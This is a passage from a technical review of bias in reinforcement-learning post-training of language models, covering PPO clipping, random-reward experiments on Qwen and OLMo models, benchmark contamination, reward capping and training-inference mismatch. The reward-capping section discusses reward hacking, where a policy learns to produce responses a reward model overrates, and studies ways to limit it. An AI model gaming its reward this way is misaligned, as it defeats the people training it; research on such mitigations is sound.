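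The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another variant, the soft gate. It gives a token's update full weight when the token's ratio is one and less weight as the ratio moves away in either direction. It can reduce the weight faster for negative advantages than for positive ones. That difference brings back a noise bias, though a different one, because positive errors count for more than negative ones once the ratio has moved. Noise then makes the token more probable whether its ratio is above or below one.

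### How large the bias can be

Two mathematical results from 2026 bound the distortion from clipping. Su and colleagues connect it to how often clipping is active. If the average KL divergence between the old and the current policy is at most κ, and both limits use the same ε, the probability that a token is at or beyond the limit that removes its gradient is at most

√(2κ) / ε.

With ε = 0.2, this bound is 22% for κ = 0.001 and 7% for κ = 0.0001. The difference between the clipped and unclipped updates is at most √(2κ) × (1 + 1/ε), multiplied by the largest possible advantage and the largest possible gradient of a log probability. Stopping a round before the policy has moved far reduces both bounds.

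A narrower clipping band is not necessarily safer, because more tokens lie outside it. For a fixed κ, halving ε doubles the upper bound on how often clipping is active. Su and colleagues caution that the actual bias may not follow this bound. Frequent clipping can also have little overall effect if the discarded updates cancel out. The full convergence theorem requires restrictive conditions, including a minimum probability for every relevant action, and does not cover PPO with neural networks in general.

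Döring and colleagues prove convergence for a version of PPO that goes over each batch several times in random order. One of their error terms comes from the chance that clipping is active. It grows with the learning rate and the number of updates per round, and shrinks as the clipping range ε increases. Their theory also explains why developers accept the bias, since the additional biased steps can speed up learning without new responses when the learning rate is well below its ideal value.

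Unlike standard PPO, their version of clipping drops every gradient outside the band, whatever the sign of the advantage. When the advantage is random and averages zero, this rule creates no pull in either direction. The theorem therefore covers the loss of information from clipping but not the one-sided loss that changes entropy. Su and colleagues keep PPO's dependence on the sign, but their bound limits only the size of the distortion. The evidence for its direction is still Park and colleagues' decomposition and experiments.

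## Why random rewards can raise test scores

If the approaches a model uses most often are also its most accurate, clipping could raise its test scores by reducing entropy, even when the rewards are random. Several research groups have tested this by training language models on random rewards. Scores can rise substantially, but the groups disagree about whether clipping is the cause.

### Training on coin flips

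In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics. Each response received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

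GRPO compares each response with the average of its group, so if most of the randomly rewarded responses are right, most of the penalized ones are too. The fact that most of the reinforced responses are right therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help. Accuracy ended up 15 to 20 points higher whether the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 responses contain a rewarded one, and the other groups have no effect on the model.

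Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code and predicts its output because it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained code. Of these, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

According to the paper, clipping amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, because the upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes code, and its answers are accurate when it does. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. The Llama models wrote no code. Random rewards usually gave the OLMo and Llama models no gain, and sometimes made them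 worse. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

The switch to code accounts for only part of the gain. If responses with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have produced roughly half of the gain, bringing overall accuracy to about 59.5%. A prompt that made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

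When Shao and colleagues put a passage of Latin placeholder text before each problem, the untrained model scored 68.8%, almost as high as its score after training on random rewards. Most of the 21.4-point gain therefore need not reflect new skill, because the model could already solve these problems but did so less often with the default prompt.

### What happened without clipping

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues compared ordinary training with three versions in which clipping could not occur. One version removed clipping from the objective. The other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of responses was used for only one update, when the current and old policies are still identical. Averaged over several runs with different random seeds, accuracy rose with clipping but showed no reliable gain without it. Code use and the average probability of the model's tokens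 also rose with clipping, while token probabilities stayed roughly constant without it.

The two versions with changed batch sizes are weak evidence because they made only an eighth as many updates, which gave them less opportunity to change the model. The version without limits made the same number of updates as the original, but its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The experiment is evidence that clipping made the gain more consistent, but it does not establish that the gain required clipping.

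Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and training data and found the opposite pattern, with runs that often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They say the only difference in settings was that their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction as part of their own default prompt. This model is so sensitive to prompts that even a small difference could matter.

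A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also improved without clipping. This Llama model, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. Around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed, so clipping may have been necessary to sustain the gain.

A third group, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms in the 2025 research note *Heuristics Considered Harmful*. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which do not clip, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, which do. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a separate test with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward whichever choice was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic method without clipping, did not.

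Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to clipping and to GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. Clipping is the likelier cause, because random advantages still average zero after the division, so dividing cannot produce a consistent drift here by itself. They see a gain under random rewards as a warning about the algorithm and think it should not be used to support claims about reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell's group also used shorter responses, different training problems, smaller batches and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the others.

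| Study | Accuracy with clipping | Accuracy without clipping | Concentration on likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Up by about 21 points | No gain on average, wide variation | Rose with clipping, steady without |
| Chen and colleagues | Sometimes fell | Often rose | Rose with clipping, fell without |
| Oertell and colleagues | Up or down, depending on the seed | Flat, with other algorithms | Rose with GRPO, steady with REINFORCE (two-choice problem) |

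### A small bias against a large noise

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to provide a useful training signal. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. They split the objective for a response into its value without clipping (the raw term) and the correction made by the upper limit. With this experiment's settings, they calculate that the average absolute size of the raw term is at least 17.15 times that of the correction.

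This comparison shows that the correction is small beside the noise at any one time, but it ignores direction, so it can't show which matters more over a whole run. Under random rewards the raw term is positive as often as it is negative, so most of it cancels over K updates and its total typically grows with √K, whereas the total of a correction that always points the same way grows with K.

Suppose the raw term has a typical size of 17 per update and the correction is a constant 1. The correction's total equals the raw term's typical total after 17², or 289, updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates per step makes 2,400 updates, after which the correction adds up to 2,400 and the raw term typically adds up to about 830.

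These numbers illustrate the principle and do not estimate the real effect. The true ratio may be far above 17, because the theorem gives only a lower bound, and clipping's effect may change direction as tokens move in and out of the band. The theorem also concerns the value of the objective, but training updates the model using the gradient. A token with a probability ratio of 1.21 adds almost nothing to the correction, yet if its advantage is positive, clipping removes its entire gradient.

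The same paper's entropy measurements are better evidence that a small bias can matter. Under random rewards, entropy rose in the runs without clipping and fell steadily in the runs with it, even though clipping never affected more than one token in 500.

The rise in entropy without clipping also comes from noise passing through a curved function. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect for a model with two choices. On average, random rewards lower entropy when the likelier choice has a probability below 0.824 and raise it when that probability is higher. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because entropy as a function of the gap between the two logits is concave when the choices are close and convex when one dominates. One choice often dominates in a language model, so unclipped noise tends to spread probability more evenly across its choices.

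Accuracy is also a curved function of the model's parameters, so updates that average zero can still change accuracy on average, even without clipping. The flat training curve that Oertell and colleagues expected is therefore a good approximation for small updates, but it is not guaranteed over a long run.

### Whether stronger models lose less

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call reward misalignment. Take a group of G responses of which n are correct. With true rewards, the correct responses together score n(G − n)/G more than they would if each had received the group's average reward. Random rewards take away some of this credit by giving 0 to correct responses and 1 to wrong ones. The credit lost has

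mean n(G − n)/G and variance n(G − n)/(4G).

With 16 responses, the average loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. On this account, random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, and the damage varies less, so the model is more likely to improve.

The formula explains the variability better than it explains the improvement. The average loss equals the credit that true rewards would have given, so correct responses get no net credit on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less only because true rewards would have given it less credit. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 has the same average loss as one with 14. Smaller fluctuations can make training steadier, but they do not raise accuracy.

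The experiments suggest that a model's strength somehow matters. When Chen and colleagues trained models on harder problems from past AIME competitions, random rewards improved QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the accuracy of the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little gain. The still smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains even on the easier training set. A good explanation would have to include what the stronger models have that random updates can bring out.

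### Whether the model had seen the test

One possible explanation is that the model had memorized the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the models, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem. The contrast is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

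The gains from random rewards also shrink on newer problems. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME problems. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the true ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

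Wu, Zhang and colleagues randomly generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with true rewards steadily improved accuracy on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards, which favor wrong answers, quickly reduced accuracy. They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, explains the gains on MATH-500. But random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty, so random rewards could also have failed here because none of the model's common habits help with this task.

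They also found that part of the apparent gain came from the chat template, the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation. The template lowered the untrained model's score, and training mostly restored the score it had without the template.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network by tracking perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The training rewarded specific wrong answers, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about random rewards.

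The same paper located the recall in layers 18 to 20 of the network. Scaling the activity of selected neurons could raise or lower performance on contaminated problems. The paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule also includes questions the model learned to solve another way or got right by luck, so the analysis assumes part of what it is meant to establish.

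Recall and clipping are compatible explanations. A memorized solution is a likely continuation, and clipping could make likely continuations more frequent. Random rewards would then raise scores on contaminated benchmarks by making the model recall memorized solutions more often. A harder test of the contamination account is whether random rewards can help with problems that were in no model's training data. Chen and colleagues cite the gains of R1-Distill-Llama-8B as evidence against the contamination account, but they also report that this model's base and teacher models show contamination on MATH-500.

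### The same responses, two different learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The study used OLMo-2 because its developers have released checkpoints, or saved versions, from throughout its training. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, which uses mostly web text, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. The earlier checkpoint solved 2.5% of the problems, and the later one 13.5%.

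Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and set. Within a set, both checkpoints received the same responses and rewards.

| Source of the responses | Learner | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
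| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Response quality was the same for both learners, so it cannot explain the difference, and reward misalignment is therefore not a complete explanation. The result is weaker evidence about clipping, because clipping acts on the learner's own probabilities, which differed between the checkpoints.

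The best results are much more striking than the averages, but the best of 16 runs is a selected score, so it tends to be higher in whichever group varies more. The run that reached 80.0% is an extreme example. The other 15 runs in its group ended at about 13.9% on average, barely above their starting point of 13.5%, so that one run accounts for almost all of the group's average gain of 4.5 points. The comparison on the later checkpoint's responses is more robust, since leaving out the run that reached 57.0% lowers the average gain only from 13.7 to about 11.7 points.

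Gains from random rewards also appeared and disappeared between neighboring checkpoints, so a model's ability to benefit from them does not grow smoothly with its training. When each of twelve mid-training checkpoints was trained on its own fresh responses, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Half of the eight runs that produced the highest average reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

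Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation. The 68.5% is again a maximum, but both conditions had 32 runs, so the difference cannot be due to the number of attempts. Training seems to have strengthened a general way of responding to math prompts that the model already had.

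### Entropy and accuracy

The effect of clipping on entropy is well supported. Park and colleagues measured it directly, and it also appears in experiments by groups that disagree on most other points.

Its effect on accuracy is contested. Two groups removed the limits from the same model under similar settings and got opposite results. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Lower entropy also does not guarantee higher accuracy, because it can concentrate a model on wrong solutions. Chen and colleagues observed this in a run on difficult problems, where the model became more certain but settled on a poor strategy.

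A more decisive experiment would remove only the clipping limits, keep the number of updates the same, and report the average over many seeds. It would also use problems the model had never seen and a prompt under which the untrained model already performs at its best.

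## Clipped gradients, capped rewards and noisy probability ratios

Training pipelines also limit the size of gradients and rewards, and these limits can turn noise into bias. The probability ratio that PPO compares with its limits is noisy because different programs compute its numerator and denominator.

### Clipping each example's gradient

A single unusual example can produce a very large gradient, so trainers often clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length. Most clip the average gradient of a batch. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, clips each example's gradient before averaging.

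Suppose a program estimates the mean of data that are 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The true mean is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, each 0 pulls an estimate x down with strength x, and each 10 pulls it up with strength 10 − x. The pulls balance at 1, where 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. If the program clips each example's gradient at 1, a 10 pulls with strength only 1. The pulls then balance where 0.9x = 0.1, so the estimate settles near 0.11. More data doesn't remove this bias, because clipping shrinks the gradient from every 10.

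With a limit of c, the estimate settles at c/9 for any c up to 9. It is correct only when the limit is high enough that no gradient is clipped at the true mean. Clipping the batch average causes much less error here. In a batch of 100, the average gradient at the true mean has a standard deviation of 0.3 and rarely exceeds 1, so training settles within 0.001 of the true mean.

As with clipped scores, the problem doesn't arise when the noise is symmetric. If the data are −2 and 4 with equal probability, the mean is again 1, and the gradients at the mean are 3 and −3. Clipping turns them into 1 and −1, which still cancel. In skewed data, clipping shrinks the rare large gradients more than the common small ones, so rare kinds of training examples that require a large correction have too little influence on training.

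*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that clipping exact gradients affects only the speed of training, while clipping noisy gradients causes a bias that a smaller step size cannot remove. For some noise distributions, training settles about one standard deviation of the noise away from any correct solution. The paper credits Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) with the earlier observation that clipping can cause bias.

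Clipping can still bias training when the limit is set from the data. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyzes a limit equal to the median gradient size, with two equally likely targets at 0 and −r. Training that starts above both targets stops at 0, although the best answer is halfway between them. It stops because the limit shrinks with the smaller gradient and reaches zero at that target. Symmetric data therefore do not prevent bias when the limit moves. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) proves convergence when extreme gradients are common, but its proof requires a limit that grows during training.

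Error feedback is a more direct correction. *Clip21* (2023) keeps a running estimate v of the gradient from each data source and clips only the change:

v_new = v_old + clip(g − v_old).

Near the true mean in the example above, the gradient g from a 10 is −9. With a clipping limit of 1, v starts at zero and reaches −9 after nine steps, after which clipping changes nothing. *Clip21* proves that gradient descent with this correction converges at the same rate as without clipping. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) applies error feedback to private training. The *Clip21* method relies on revisiting the same data sources, so it does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses every round.

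### Capping rewards

A cap on rewards penalizes variance, because it lowers the reward of a response truly at the cap by 0.40σ on average, as calculated earlier. Reward models usually give the same text the same score every time, so σ here is the spread of their errors over similar responses. Suppose two kinds of response both have a true reward at the cap of 1.0, but one has σ = 0.1 and the other has σ = 0.5. Their average rewards after capping are 0.96 and 0.80, so training would favor the first kind. It would even favor responses with a true reward of 0.9 and σ = 0.1, which average 0.89 after capping, over the noisier ones with a true reward of 1.0.

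Developers cap rewards despite this drawback to limit reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The highest scores are the most likely to be overestimates, and a cap removes the incentive to pursue them.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge how often the responses beat those of the original model. In the Gemma2-2B runs, this win rate began to fall once the reward passed about 6, even as the reward kept rising. Lowering a fixed cap on the reward reduced the problem.

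Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not prevent reward hacking. A likely reason is that these limits rise with the rewards, so the policy can always gain by pushing scores higher. A fixed upper bound seems to help.

The best method in the study applied a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to a response's reward minus the reward of a reference response. The curve is steepest where the two rewards are equal and flattens gradually above that. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions, its win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than the alternatives' win rates.

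The sigmoid bends downward above the reference, so noise still lowers the average reward of good responses. A response that is 2 points better than the reference gets a reward of 0.88 without noise but 0.84 on average with σ = 1. Below the reference, the curve bends upward, so noise raises the average reward of poor responses. For a good reward model, this distortion may outweigh the sigmoid's benefit, but these experiments suggest that reward hacking was the larger problem for the models tested.

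### The gap between the two engines

Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with an inference engine built for speed and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Even with identical weights, the two engines round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This training-inference mismatch can be measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's, which is close to the relative difference when the gap is small.

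The size of the gap depends on the numerical formats. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap of about 0.02 per token when the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, and less than 0.001 with a 16-bit format. The gap stayed roughly constant during training. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average gap was small, but the largest in a batch was sometimes near 1.0, which means one probability was almost three times the other.

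The ratio averages exactly one over the tokens that the inference engine draws, but its logarithm averages less than zero unless the engines agree. Suppose the inference engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the training engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which average one. Their logarithms are 0.182 and −0.223, which average −0.020. When the gap between the engines is small, the average logarithm is roughly minus half the logarithm's variance.

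*Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), an account by the AI software company Hugging Face, measured this bias directly. With training in 32-bit precision and inference in BF16, a common 16-bit format, the gap averaged −0.0105 with a standard deviation of 0.149. The rule gives −0.011, but the agreement is partly luck, since individual steps fit the rule much less well.

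Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, attribute the bias to a selection effect, a small winner's curse. The inference engine is more likely to draw a token when rounding happens to raise that token's probability, so the drawn tokens tend to be ones whose probability it overestimates. The paper also proves that, for rounding errors of limited size, the largest possible gap is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the gap almost disappears for near-certain tokens. Hugging Face found gaps about 50 times larger for very rare tokens than for common ones.

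Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the engines' disagreement from the token's probability. If ε is the difference in log-odds between the engines, then

ratio − 1 = (1 − p) × (e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.5, the ratio is 1.64 for a token with probability 0.01 but 1.006 for one with probability 0.99. The measured median of ε was zero at every level of confidence, and its spread changed by less than a factor of two. This is compatible with a negative average log ratio, because a median of zero does not imply an average of zero.

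### How the gap interferes with training

PPO's limits apply to the whole ratio, so clipping can remove the gradient of a token whose probability has not changed. A log-probability gap of 0.25 alone gives a ratio of 1.28, above the usual limit of 1.2. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. In a simple test that rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for shorter responses, the gap alone put 17.2% of tokens outside the limits at the fifth step, while changes in the policy put 0.4% outside. The model barely improved in 100 steps.

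Two interventions suggest that clipping caused that failure. Removing the gap from the ratio restored learning, as did keeping the gap but widening the limits until clipping never occurred. A learning rate ten times higher also restored learning.

The negative mean of the log-probability gap has little effect on which limit removes more tokens. If the gap is normal with a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, about 10% of ratios exceed 1.2 and 8% fall below 0.8. The spread causes most of the clipping, and the upper limit removes more tokens because it is closer to one on a logarithmic scale.

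Mismatch can also damage training without any clipping. Using REINFORCE, the zero-mismatch study compared a standard inference engine with one it built to match the training engine's probabilities exactly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, validation reward with the standard engine fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with the matching engine it reached 0.534.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a persistent drift. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The expected update is zero if the training and inference engines compute the same probabilities. Otherwise, the inference engine draws some tokens more often than the training engine's probabilities imply, and reinforcing those tokens pulls the trained policy toward the inference engine's version. The inference engine then receives the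 new weights and adds its own rounding errors again, so the pull continues.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which shrinks the drift but does not remove it. A partly written response that is likely to succeed still has a positive expected advantage, so the drift pulls the policy toward the inference engine. If the response contains a mistake, its expected advantage is negative and the drift pulls the policy away from the engine.

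### Removing the gap or correcting for it

The cleanest remedy is to make the engines' outputs match. FP16, an older 16-bit format, distinguishes nearby numbers eight times more finely than BF16 but covers a smaller range. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that using FP16 in both engines made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. This reduces bias without adding variance, though very large models may produce numbers outside FP16's range.

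Raising precision in only one engine is less dependable. The failed Hugging Face run used more precise arithmetic for training than for inference, and running both in BF16 fixed it. Qi and colleagues stabilized BF16 training by using 32-bit inference, but this made generation almost three times slower.

Another approach is to recompute the old probabilities with the training engine. Both probabilities in PPO's ratio then come from the same engine, which prevents phantom clipping, but the inference engine still sampled the tokens. In the zero-mismatch study's GRPO runs, training reward with recomputed ratios fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. Reward also fell to about 0.4 when the ratios used the inference engine's recorded probabilities instead. With the matching engine, it stayed around 0.93.

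The inference engine samples the tokens, so importance weights correct each token's update by multiplying it by the training engine's probability for that token divided by the inference engine's. Exact weights remove the bias in how each token is sampled but increase the update's variance. In a trained model that Yu and colleagues studied, the upper bound on this variance was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as without weights.

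Truncation caps each importance weight, which reduces variance but adds some bias, as the caps in CISPO do. Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.03 and the inference engine gives it 0.01. Its exact weight is 3, which makes up for the token appearing only a third as often as it should. With a cap of 2, the token counts as if its probability were 0.02. This underweighting mainly affects rare tokens, because only they can have such large ratios. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the log-odds difference, which treats equal disagreements between the engines equally. Their method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested.

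Per-token weights also leave earlier tokens uncorrected. Weighting the whole response fixes this but multiplies many ratios together, which increases the variance. Qi and colleagues compared these options on problems the model could already solve sometimes. In BF16, GRPO with truncated per-token weights peaked at 82% or 88% training accuracy, depending on the software, and then collapsed. Training with whole-response weights, and dropping responses whose weight exceeded a limit, remained stable and reached 95%, but learning was slow. FP16 with ordinary importance weights reached 99%.

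Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift with score centering, which calculates the average update direction under the inference engine's probabilities and subtracts it from each token's direction. A constant reward then produces no expected update, whichever engine chose the tokens. The correction does not depend on which token was drawn, so drawing a rare token cannot make it extremely large.

Li, Zhou and Lan tested these corrections on Qwen3-0.6B with arithmetic puzzles. One inference engine used 8-bit numbers. Another used 16-bit numbers but kept the original weights for all 40 training steps, to simulate an extreme case of the delay in systems that generate and train at the same time. The table shows accuracy after training. Accuracy before training was 8.2%.

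| Correction | 8-bit inference | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Matching engine and weights | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The test had only 64 problems, so the small differences within the 8-bit column mean little, but the contrast between the columns is much larger. Rounding error stays about the same size, and score centering removes most of its effect. With outdated weights, the gap between those weights and the current policy grows as the policy changes, and any remaining bias enters the next update and widens the gap further. Importance weights help to break this loop, but only while the ratios stay close together.

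Some recent systems combine the approaches. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating language models, drops tokens with extreme ratios and uses score centering to remove the resulting drift. It also rejects responses generated more than four updates earlier, which limits the gap.

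## Dropping groups in which every answer scores the same

GRPO also discards a prompt's responses when they all get the same reward, whatever their probability ratios, so only groups with both right and wrong answers affect the model. This is selection by a noisy score, because luck partly determines whether a group is mixed.

Suppose the model writes G responses to a prompt, and a checker gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If k answers are right, the group's mean reward is k/G, which GRPO uses as its baseline. With two right answers out of eight, the baseline is 0.25, so the right answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the baseline, so every advantage is zero.

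If the model's true success rate on the prompt is p, the chance of such a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The chance that all eight responses in a group score the same is 0.8% for a prompt the model solves half the time, 43% at a success rate of 0.1, and 92% at 0.01. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, as would 17% of groups of 64.

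*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and draws more prompts until every group in the batch has both correct and incorrect answers. Without it, more groups contain only correct answers as the model improves, so fewer prompts contribute to each update and the gradient gets noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised the system's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes.

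### The baseline in mixed groups

Over all groups, the mean reward k/G averages exactly p, so it is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that this is no longer true once the unanimous groups are gone. The all-right groups occur with probability p^G and have a mean of 1, so they contribute p^G to the overall average of p. The all-wrong groups contribute nothing. The mixed groups must supply the remaining p − p^G, and dividing by how often they occur gives their average:

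(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

For G = 8 and p = 0.1, the average score in mixed groups is 0.1/0.57, or about 0.176. The baseline in these groups is therefore 0.076 too high on average, which makes every response's advantage too low by the same amount. For an easy prompt with p = 0.9, the average is 0.824, so the baseline is too low and the advantages are too high. At p = 0.5 the two effects cancel.

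The error is also frequent. If success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and groups have at most eight responses, a mixed group underestimates the advantage more than 63% of the time for prompts with p below 0.5, and more than 78% of the time for prompts with p below 0.25. When p is below 1/G, a mixed group always underestimates the advantage, because it has at least one right answer and so its mean cannot be lower than 1/G.

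Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in real data. They took prompts on which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one right answer out of eight, 50 from each of two training sets, and sampled 128 new responses to each. On 24 prompts from one set and 15 from the other, fewer than one in eight of the new responses were right, which they present as evidence of underestimated advantages. But on the remaining 26 and 35 prompts, at least one in eight were right, so for most prompts the original baseline was not too high. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds the prompt fixed and averages over its mixed groups. The experiment selected prompts by a low score, and such prompts tend to be easier than the score suggests.

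### Reweighting by difficulty

Yang and colleagues' correction is History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's success rate across recent batches and treats a prompt as hard if its group's mean is below C and as easy if it is above. It then multiplies the advantages by

λ × e^(C − k/G) for right answers and λ × e^(k/G − C) for wrong answers,

where λ is a constant. If C is 0.5 and one answer out of eight is right, the right answer's advantage grows by a factor of 1.45 and the wrong answers' advantages shrink to 0.69 of their size, before multiplication by λ.

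On five mathematics benchmarks, HA-DW raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO from 46.5% to 48.7%. The gain was 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW raised the 4B model's score only to about 47.0%. With the same total number of generated tokens, HA-DW reached 48.0%, so longer responses explain only part of its advantage. Five repeated runs gave gains of 1.4 to 3.2 points per benchmark, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to one lucky run.

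The choice of λ is harder to interpret. The 48.7% average is the best result among seven values of λ compared on the same benchmarks, and λ = 1 gave 47.4%. Yet λ multiplies every advantage equally, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that optimizers such as AdamW, which these runs used, are largely insensitive to gradient size, so changing λ should have made little difference. HA-DW's benefit also depends on reliable rewards. Flipping some of the rewards on hard prompts shrank its lead over GRPO from 2.2 points to 0.6.

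### Whether the bias reaches the model

The gains show that HA-DW can help, but not that the biased baseline was harmful. The simplest case to check is an on-policy update (the model trains on responses it has just written) with no clipping and no division by the standard deviation.

Take one response with reward R. Its baseline contains its own reward with weight 1/G, and the other G − 1 responses, which average p whatever this response does. Over all groups, its advantage therefore averages

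(G − 1)/G × (R − p).

This is the true advantage multiplied by a constant. Here is its breakdown for a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight.

| Response | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Chance that its group is mixed | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.900 | 0.788 | Almost 100% | 0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | 52% | −0.088 |

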